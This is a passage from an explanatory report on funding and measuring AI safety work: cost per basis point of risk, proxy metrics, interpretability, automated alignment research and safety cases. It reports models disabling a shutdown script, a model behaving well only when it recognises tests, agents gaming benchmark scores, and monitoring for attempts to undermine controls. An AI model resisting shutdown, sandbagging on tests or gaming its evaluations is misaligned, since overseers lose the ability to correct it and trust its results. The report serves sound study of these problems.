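| Chance of success | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Fraction of the pathway removed | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
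| Would not have happened anyway | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Cost per basis point** | **$1.6 billion** | **$20 million** | **$250,000** |

The two extremes are more than 6,000 times apart, but both are very unlikely if the errors are independent, because an input that is too high will often be offset by another that is too low. If the foundation is 90% sure that each input is within a factor of three of the truth, the combined factor is 3^√4 = 9 instead of 3^4 = 81. The 90% range then runs from about $2.2 million to $180 million per basis point.

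In practice, errors are rarely fully independent. A grantmaker who likes an applicant may overestimate both the chance of success and the size of the effect. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to roughly $600,000 to $650 million.

An estimate this rough is still enough to decide between some projects. If the foundation compares the DNA campaign with another project against AI-assisted epidemics, the total risk and the epidemics' share of it appear in both estimates and cancel out. People who disagree about whether the total risk is 1% or 20% can therefore agree on the ranking. Suppose the chance of success and the fraction of risk removed are each uncertain by a factor of three for both projects, with independent errors. A project that looks twice as cost-effective has about a 70% chance of being the better one. It has to look nine times as cost-effective before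 the foundation can be 95% sure.

The formula also sets an upper limit on what a project can achieve. A $50 million project against a pathway that makes up 0.1% of a 10% total risk can remove at most 1 basis point of risk, even if it is certain to eliminate the pathway. If the foundation has enough projects it trusts at $20 million per basis point, it can turn this one down without estimating anything else.

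### Published estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much the United States as a whole should spend. He started from the value that US government agencies put on preventing a death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that sum spread over the period comes to 5–10% of income a year.

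That is what complete protection would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how far the money lowers the risk, and for this Jones had to make assumptions. In his baseline case there is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Half of this risk will remain whatever anyone spends, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, a total of 1.58 years of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk in the baseline case were 0.1% instead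 of 1%, the best level of spending would be zero.

Even with no weight on future generations, these results imply far more spending than anyone plans. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, over 160 times what the main philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

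However, the large budgets come from the high value placed on life, not from evidence that the spending would work. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so the first dollars spent in the baseline case reduce risk at about $840 billion per basis point, some 40,000 times the price of the DNA campaign. Someone who believes that some projects can reduce risk at $20 million per basis point has a much stronger case for funding them than Jones makes, but no reason to think those projects could use trillions of dollars. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) also feared that $100 billion a year could do net harm, because people in the field already accuse each other of making the risk worse. Jones's formula rules this out because it assumes that more spending always lowers risk.

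In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) examined whether preventing extinction is worth the money if only people alive now count. If everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction from any cause this century, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk to 0.99%. He estimated the cost at $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. That is worse value than the best global health charities offer, but he thought it compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

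The assumed effect of the spending matters more here than the ethics. Lewis assumed that $1 billion a year for a century would reduce risk by one basis point, or $100 billion per basis point. A commenter on his post suggested a 10% risk from AI within 50 years, which an extra $1 billion of safety research could cut by a hundredth, to 9.9%. That is $100 million per basis point, a thousand times cheaper, because the risk is ten times higher and the $1 billion is spent once instead of every year for a century. Another commenter described a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk by one percentage point, at £50 million per basis point. He added that the model's cost figure should have been at least ten or a hundred times higher.

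*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...*, a post by Linch on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked other users how much they would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. An agreed price would help to rule out whole areas of work. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At $1 billion per basis point, eliminating that risk would be worth only $10 million.

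Linch himself answered $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants available, and later called this off-the-cuff and not robust. Another user, Khorton, answered $3.5 billion, based on the value of saving the lives of people alive now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing this by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. But that estimate was for research on faster responses to new pathogens. Cotra considered it a conservative lower bound on what additional money could achieve, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

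| Source of the figure | What the figure represents | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Assumed effect of the first US spending | About 840 billion |
| Lewis | Assumed effect of $1 billion a year | 100 billion |
| Cotra's interview | Cautious estimate for pathogen research | 20 billion |
| Khorton | Value of saving people alive now | 3.5 billion |
| Linch | Gut feeling about available grants | 100 million to 1 billion |
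| Commenter on Lewis's post | Guess about extra AI safety research | 100 million |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions of the risk. Lewis counted extinction from any cause, for example, while Jones counted only AI. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* collected the forum's answers and found that they clustered around $1 billion, but it was unclear whether everyone meant the risk over the whole century.

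The answers also differ because "dollars per basis point" can mean three things, which *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) distinguishes. The first is what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, with each year of life valued at $50,000 or more. The second is the most a donor should pay for one before switching to global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000. The third is the lowest price at which anyone can buy one, which is the figure a donor choosing between AI projects needs. NunoSempere once worked out that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500, so treating $6,000 as a fair price would have been a mistake.

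### Setting a threshold

A funder that compares projects one at a time needs a maximum price per basis point of risk reduction. NunoSempere considered ten possible methods for setting this price in a review he wrote for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before publishing the review.

| Method | Main difficulty | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Nobody can run several copies of the world | No |
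| Shapley values | They need a separate world for every combination of contributors | No |
| Natural experiments | Most projects have too few cases to compare | No |
| Direct estimates of risk reduced | Very speculative, though every project has the same unit | Maybe |
| Asking people to compare projects' value | Slow, and hard for outsiders to check | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs, such as papers adjusted for quality | Different outputs still need a common scale | Yes |
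| Sanity checks | They settle only the clear cases | Yes |
| Other funders' decisions | Those funders have their own constraints and may be copying too | Not really |
| Expert intuition | It depends on the expert's judgement | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value | No |

A Shapley value divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. The biological test and the law requiring it lower the risk by 0.1 points only when combined, so each would get 0.05 points of credit instead of the full 0.1. A funder can approximate this by giving less credit to projects that depend on many other people.

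NunoSempere recommends intermediate outputs because an evaluator can observe them. For example, an evaluator could compare applicants a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, combining several years to get enough cases. He also supports sanity checks, because a funder only has to decide whether to pay. It may be enough to know that an organisation is doing nothing, that another available project is better in every way, or that the price is absurdly high or low.

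He worked out two limits to define an absurd price. The lower one assumes that people worried about existential risk should gladly spend all their money if it would eliminate the risk. He estimated their money at $3–15 billion and the risk at 7–30%, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. Funders should be eager to support anything cheaper. This limit rises with the money available. With $50 billion (an illustrative sum) and a risk in the middle of his range, it would be about $27 million, and the DNA campaign would fall below it.

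To set an upper limit, NunoSempere imagined the largest effort humanity could organise against a threat like misaligned AI. Between 10 and 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per basis point. A funder should reject any project that costs more than this, because even the whole world could not afford to solve the problem at that rate. The spending in Jones's baseline case costs nearly 300 times the limit, yet Jones finds it worthwhile. They can differ because Jones compares safety with what Americans would otherwise consume, while NunoSempere is checking for gross inefficiency.

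The two limits are more than 500 times apart, so many proposals will fall between them. NunoSempere therefore added a third threshold, the cost-effectiveness of technical safety research, which a funder could support instead. He guessed that the AI safety community had lowered the risk by 0.01% to 2%, and divided its cost by that reduction to get $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive suspected that several of his inputs were wrong, and thought the community might be smaller than he had assumed.

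That model's cost estimate also depends heavily on how a funder takes the average. The median is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion because it gives enormous weight to cases in which research achieves almost nothing. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion per basis point. Its average cost is about $500 million per basis point, but $1 million spent on it buys half a basis point on average, which works out to $2 million per basis point. A funder that wants the largest expected reduction should average the reductions first, then divide the spending by that average. Calculated this way, NunoSempere's figure for technical research is about $7.4 million. The same problem probably affects Lewis's mean of $9,200 per year of life, since $1 billion divided by the 330,000 years he expected it to save is only about $3,000.

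### The global health bar

Coefficient Giving already has a numerical threshold for its global health and wellbeing grants. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit, a "Coefficient Giving dollar", as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving $1 to someone who earns $500 counts as 100 units, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered the threshold from about 2,000 units per dollar spent to about 1,000, because it expected much more money in future. A grant must now provide a year of healthy life for roughly every $100.

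Coefficient Giving's staff also multiply guesses here. For example, one team asked for $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. For the project to succeed, the scanner had to pass accuracy tests, regulators had to use it, and the lead content of paint had to fall as a result. Staff estimated the probability of each step and expected the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%. That reduction is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or around 6,500 units per dollar, which easily cleared the funding bar.

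The bar can also be applied to political efforts that are unlikely to succeed. The Jones Act, a century-old law, reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. Zvi (2026) quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who calculates that the 1,000 bar would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. This implies that ten years without the law would be worth 170 billion units.

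A grant for AI legislation has much in common with this grant for work on the Jones Act. Both depend on politicians, and nobody can run a trial of either. The economic figures for the Jones Act are also less solid than they look, since the latest official estimate of its cost dates from 2002. A lack of hard data therefore can't be the whole reason AI has no equivalent bar.

The health bar can be converted into basis points. If extinction would mean the loss of 247 billion years of life, as Lewis calculated, preventing one basis point of extinction risk saves about 25 million years, worth roughly $2.5 billion at $100 a year. This threshold is useful for choosing between AI safety and global health, but of little use for choosing between AI projects, because the DNA campaign would beat it by a factor of more than 100 and many worse projects would beat it too.

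A useful bar should equal the cost-effectiveness of the weakest AI project that a funder can still afford to support. In global health, researchers have measured what cash transfers and the best charities achieve, and Open Philanthropy first set its 1,000 bar using estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, for top charities that still lacked funding. For AI safety, the nearest substitute is NunoSempere's estimate for technical research, whose upper end is about 700 times its lower end. An AI project may also increase the risk, which is hardly a concern with a lead scanner. A funder could still set a provisional AI bar in basis points and revise it as money arrives, as Coefficient does for health, but it would have to treat projects with estimates within a factor of ten of the bar as undecided.

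### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders rank areas of work by importance, tractability and neglectedness instead of using basis points. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem gets now. If each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount, an extra dollar does more good where less has been spent. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on policy research and $10 million on policy advocacy (invented figures), and the two are equally important and tractable. An extra $1 million would raise research spending by 1% or advocacy spending by 10%, so it would do ten times as much good in advocacy.

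Michael Dickens used this reasoning in a 2025 review of the field for Rethink Priorities, a think tank. He counted 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, and made a quick estimate that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. He also cited an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one. Dickens concluded that funders should pay more people to brief policymakers on existential risk and to draft legislation.

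Dickens's argument for tractability was more tentative. He thought researchers were far from solving alignment, whereas California's safety bill SB 1047 had passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. He also argued that research works best with plenty of time, and that building a consensus over 10 or 20 years would be too slow if transformative AI arrives within a decade.

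One objection to advocacy is that it can backfire. Dickens takes this seriously, partly because people he respects believe it, and he thinks telling people how important AI is has already encouraged some of them to build it. But he replies that nobody can pass a law without advocating for it, and that peaceful protests, which many people expect to backfire, increased public support in the studies he reviewed.

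The review gives stronger evidence that advocacy is a small field than that it is the best use of money. Dickens spent three months on the review, has no background in policy, and did not seriously try to measure how funding is split between technical research and policy. He focused on advocacy from the start because he already believed it was neglected, so he did not compare it with the best technical projects.

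Neglectedness can mislead in a political contest as well. Dickens notes that AI companies mostly lobby against safety regulation. If they spend $200 million to defeat a bill and its supporters spend $10 million (again invented figures), the supporters' next million may achieve very little, even though it increases their spending by 10%. An area can also be neglected because few people are good at the work.

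Ranking by importance, tractability and neglectedness requires guesses about the same quantities as the formula. Importance corresponds to the total risk and the pathway's share of it, and tractability corresponds to the chance of success and the fraction of risk removed. Funders can rank a whole area this way before any project exists, but a weak project in a neglected area may get credit for the area's score.

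### Multiplying guesses

Critics object that multiplying five guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. A board may prefer a project estimated at $20 million per basis point to one at $25 million, although the difference means almost nothing. NunoSempere accepts that evaluators who push such estimates far enough may stop trusting them. Coefficient Giving warns that models can overvalue whatever is easy to measure and undervalue basic research or policy change.

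The problem gets worse when a funder picks the highest estimate from a long list. Suppose 20 projects all truly cost $20 million per basis point, and the estimates have the ninefold error range from the DNA example. The project that looks best will typically appear to cost less than $2 million per basis point, because its errors happened to be the most favourable. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Funders can correct for it by moving extreme estimates towards the typical value, and moving them further when the evidence is weaker.

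Defenders reply that funders make these guesses whether or not they write them down, since a funder who rejects the DNA campaign as too unlikely to succeed must be assuming that its chance of success is below some level. This is true, but an experienced grantmaker's intuition may also reflect things the formula leaves out, such as whether the applicant finishes what she starts. Coefficient Giving considers such factors alongside its numbers, and may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model.

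The better reason to write the numbers down is that other people can find the mistakes. NunoSempere's review mentions a Rethink Priorities model in which $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. If 0.6% means 60 basis points, the correct figure is about $130–330 million, roughly eighty times higher. If it means 0.6% of the existing risk, the correct figure is higher still. Readers can catch this error because the review gives the figures, but they couldn't check a grantmaker's unstated impression that the project was cheap.

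## Measuring progress by proxies and intermediate milestones

A research team can't observe whether its work has made a catastrophe less likely, so it has to judge its progress by proxies and milestones. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks. A milestone is a result the team expects to reach on the way to lowering the risk. These measures are of little use unless failing work would probably score worse on the proxy or miss the milestone.

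### Choosing a proxy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a detailed account of how it picks proxies. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by examining the numbers inside it. The paper recommends that researchers start from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help to make advanced AI safe. It then has them choose a task on today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods on it first. It advises researchers who are exploring without a task in mind to set a deadline, and to stop if they have found nothing they can test by then.

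Suppose a university team wants $400,000 to detect lies told by AI agents. (The project and its figures are invented.) It could fill in this form before it starts:

| Decision | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Final goal | People who run future AI agents can tell when an agent lies about its work |
| Proxy task | Pick out the cases where a coding agent claims to have run a test that it never ran |
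| Simple method to beat | A second model reads the agent's written reasoning and catches 60% of the lies |
| Result that would end the project | After three months, the new detector catches fewer than 70%, or raises more false alarms |

The proxy task works because the team can check computer logs to see whether the agent ran the test, and so knows which claims were lies. Google DeepMind judges a task by whether success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the final goal. A detector that catches faked tests meets this criterion fairly well, though an agent may lie about its aims in a different way than it lies about tests.

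A detector that caught 65% of lies might look impressive without the simple method in the third row for comparison, but it would hardly improve on asking another model. The team should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, because after three months of work it will have thought of many reasons to continue. The number of test cases limits how small a difference this rule can depend on. With about 350 known lies for each method, the team could reliably tell a 70% detection rate from a 60% one, but it would need about 9,300 to tell 62% from 60%.

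Google DeepMind aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory idea is working. It recommends checking in with someone outside the project at the deadline and allowing only one extension, also of fixed length. It accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer.

Sometimes there is no good task yet. The team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but it is too unsure what these models will look like to study them productively now. A funder could reasonably postpone such a project instead of accepting a poor proxy for it.

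### Why Google DeepMind changed course

The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out what each part computes, and it spent much of 2024 on a tool for this called a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, and most of the individual numbers have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept a person could recognise.

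The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the lists using a given number of entries. New designs kept reducing the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a smaller error meant for safety.

In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a more practical test, in which they tried to detect prompts asking for help with something harmful, including jailbreaks. They compared detectors built from autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 came from different sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data.

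The detectors built on autoencoders did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar one. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 entries fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

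This was partly because the autoencoders lost relevant information. A linear probe did about 0.05 worse on the unfamiliar prompts when applied to the rebuilt lists instead of the originals.

The autoencoders helped find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have used question marks as a shortcut. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the result slightly understates what autoencoders can do. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. Two members of the DeepMind team took part in that study, so it isn't fully independent. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that the accuracy of the rebuilt lists may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

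Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on autoencoders after disappointing results on one task and similar findings by other groups on other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They did not think the one task was enough reason by itself, and they still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. A funder that had paid for lower reconstruction error would have recorded steady success throughout.

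### The move to proxy tasks

By December 2025 the team had given up completely reverse-engineering models as its main aim. It argued that researchers easily fool themselves without a practical test, and that better tests had become available because models had begun to show worrying behaviour that was previously hypothetical. It also thought advanced AI might arrive within two to five years, and gave this enough weight to prefer work that would pay off in that time. It thought an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks, though it did not ask everyone to stop trying to reverse-engineer models.

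Its leading example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. The final goal was to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available models to practise on. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

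The 8% figure is uncertain because subtracting the pattern might itself have made the model behave badly, if the pattern also contained ideas related to misconduct. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

In the team's own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they stopped there without examining its internals. The explanation may not apply to every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

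A proxy task can also be too easy. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind thinks highly of this work but points out that the colleagues had access to the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious. Some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might find nothing if a model developed a hidden goal by itself.

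### When a proxy drifts from the goal

One objection to the new approach is that a team working hard to improve a proxy will drift from its real goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it.

Suppose a filter blocks 40% of dangerous requests, both on a test and in real use. Each month, its developers can either improve it in general, which adds 2 percentage points to both rates, or teach it the phrases the test happens to use, which adds 4 points to the test score and nothing in real use.

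| How the developers spend a year | Test score | Blocked in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months on general improvement, three on the test's phrases | 70% | 58% |
| Twelve months on the test's phrases | 88% | 40% |

If a funder pays for each point on the test, developers earn the most by spending the whole year on its phrases, even though this adds no protection. The test may have been a good guide before the funder offered the money, because among developers who gave it little attention, those with higher scores would mostly have had better filters.

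Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail to catch a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could differ from the goal, and to replace it when it does.

A critic who otherwise supports the approach replied that this doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal before they had wasted months on it. The advice should work for a team that wants to find out, but it is less reliable when the team's next grant depends on the score. In that case, someone else should check whether the proxy still tracks the goal.

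### What measurement can crowd out

Another objection is that judging research by practical results leaves less room for understanding how models work. Studying a model's internals is slow and expensive. If every project has to beat cheap methods that ignore the internals, only projects that improve a metric will survive, even if others would have taught researchers more.

For example, researchers using sparse autoencoders found signals inside a model that indicate whether it recognises a person or place. When they altered these signals, the model made up facts about things it didn't know, or declined to answer simple questions about things it did. This explains part of how models work, but a funder that asked only for fewer made-up facts might have funded better training data instead.

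Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who claim to understand a behaviour can predict what will change it, as with the altered signals or the clearer instruction to Gemini. Google DeepMind insists on comparisons with simple methods mainly when a project offers a new method. When a project offers an explanation, the company cares more about whether the predictions are correct and nontrivial.

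The group also accepts part of the objection. Its members disagree about how much of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity, but agree that some of it should. They describe a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that finds practical tasks more useful for checking a result than for guiding the work. In one project, the team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. It eventually found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent this character. Only then did the team ask whether strengthening the pattern could make the model harder to jailbreak, and it might have found nothing useful if it had started with a task.

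This is a good answer if the people who judge the research count a correct prediction as a research result. A score is easier to report to a foundation's board, so the pressure towards scores will probably continue even where the research team knows better. One commenter on the post doubted that researchers can plan for important discoveries at all. That doubt is more relevant to how much of a budget should go to unmeasured work than to how to choose a proxy.

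### Automated researchers

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves, as long as someone gives them a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an Anthropic study in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
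|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model holds to be false, when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
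| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw one another's results. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

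share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The program combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40% but have a geometric mean of zero, while one that closed 30% on all three would score 30%. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark and couldn't concentrate on the easiest. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

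The agents never saw the questions in these benchmarks, and didn't know that each failure also had a held-out benchmark. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that tests a model in open-ended conversations, and found improvements for almost every failure.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research then had up to eight hours each to propose ideas. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

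Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. This was a serious handicap because an idea that failed to improve one benchmark got zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the agents' score more. The held-out benchmarks and the conversations show that the agents' gains were not all luck, but not how well the people would have done with more attempts.

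The agents are also much cheaper. They cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Safety funding is easiest to spend on goals that already have a way to measure progress. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other important parts of safety research depend on judgements that are hard to check. Automated research on these could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model.

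Cheap research labour makes a good proxy more valuable, because a funder who pays for one new benchmark may get hundreds of attempts to improve on it within days. It also makes a bad proxy more damaging, because the same attempts will exploit its flaws. In the Anthropic study, agents that had only one benchmark to improve made gains that didn't carry over to other tests. In another of the study's experiments, agents that had to propose more original methods for sycophancy did at least as well as ordinary agents on the benchmarks, but worse in the conversations.

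Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these cases was among the methods the study reported. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a system that tried harder could manipulate the scoring itself.

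### Safety cases

Some goals are too broad to measure with a single score. For these, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The safety case divides an overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A funder can then treat checking one of these claims as a milestone.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document safety in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to argue for the safety of AI models as rigorously as engineers do for aircraft or nuclear plants.

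OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations would examine some of this evidence. One of them is Apollo Research, which had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The newsletter thezvi quotes the four claims they will assess:

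- Training did not encourage models to undermine controls.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, somebody could detect that reasoning.

These claims need to be read together, because an assessor who checked the third without the fourth could easily give false reassurance. Suppose a model has tried to undermine its controls three times, and OpenAI's monitors independently have a 90% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that they miss all three is only 0.1%, so a clean record would be strong evidence of good behaviour. If the monitors detect only 20% of attempts, the chance of a clean record rises to 51%, and it would be very little evidence of good behaviour.

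Among the other assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks on an outside check of how well OpenAI's tests serve as proxies for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will apply interpretability tools to models in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

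Critics say the assessors will see too little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

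The critics have a point, because a company that chooses which evidence an assessor sees can influence which claims pass. Apollo can at least publish the questions it could not assess, so that readers can distinguish claims that passed from claims nobody properly checked. A safety case can also omit a danger entirely. For example, all four of Apollo's claims could be true of a model that readily helps a criminal.

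### Checking the proxy

A funder can use several checks to find out whether a proxy still tracks the risk.

| Check | What to ask for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | A second set of questions that the team never sees | Flaws that both sets share |
| Several proxies | Improvement on three or more tests from different sources, with no credit for a gain on only one | Dangers that none of the tests covers |
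| Outside scoring | Somebody with no stake in the result runs the test and chooses the cases | Evidence that the developer withholds |
| Expiry date | A date, or the release of a more capable model, after which old scores no longer count | Problems that appear before the date |
| Comparison with real use | Evidence that systems with better scores also behave better in use | Failures too rare to count |

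The gap between scores on the ordinary test and a held-out one is the easiest warning sign to watch. In the filter example, fresh questions that resembled real attacks would have shown a gap of 12 points for the developers who mostly made general improvements and 48 points for those who taught to the test. This partly answers the critic who asked how a team would notice its proxy drifting, but only if the fresh questions resemble real attacks. A funder also has to keep replacing the questions, because a team scored on the same ones every week will gradually learn how to do well on them.

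Expiry dates for tests matter because models change faster than the tests do. Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour gave a misleading 0% once a model had learned to recognise them, even though the tests hadn't changed. When a team replaces an old test with a harder one, it should run both on the same models for a while so that it can compare the scores.

Comparing a proxy with behaviour in real use is the most convincing check and the hardest to carry out. Suppose a model lies about its work in one conversation in 10,000, and a new version with a better honesty score is supposed to halve that rate. A developer would need to examine about 470,000 conversations with each version to have a good chance of confirming the improvement. A large AI company has that many, but it would have to let an outsider study them without exposing its users' private information. No such records exist for an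 attack that kills a million people, so the funder has to rely on whether the proxy predicts smaller failures along the same pathway.

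## Deciding how much money to tie to measurable targets

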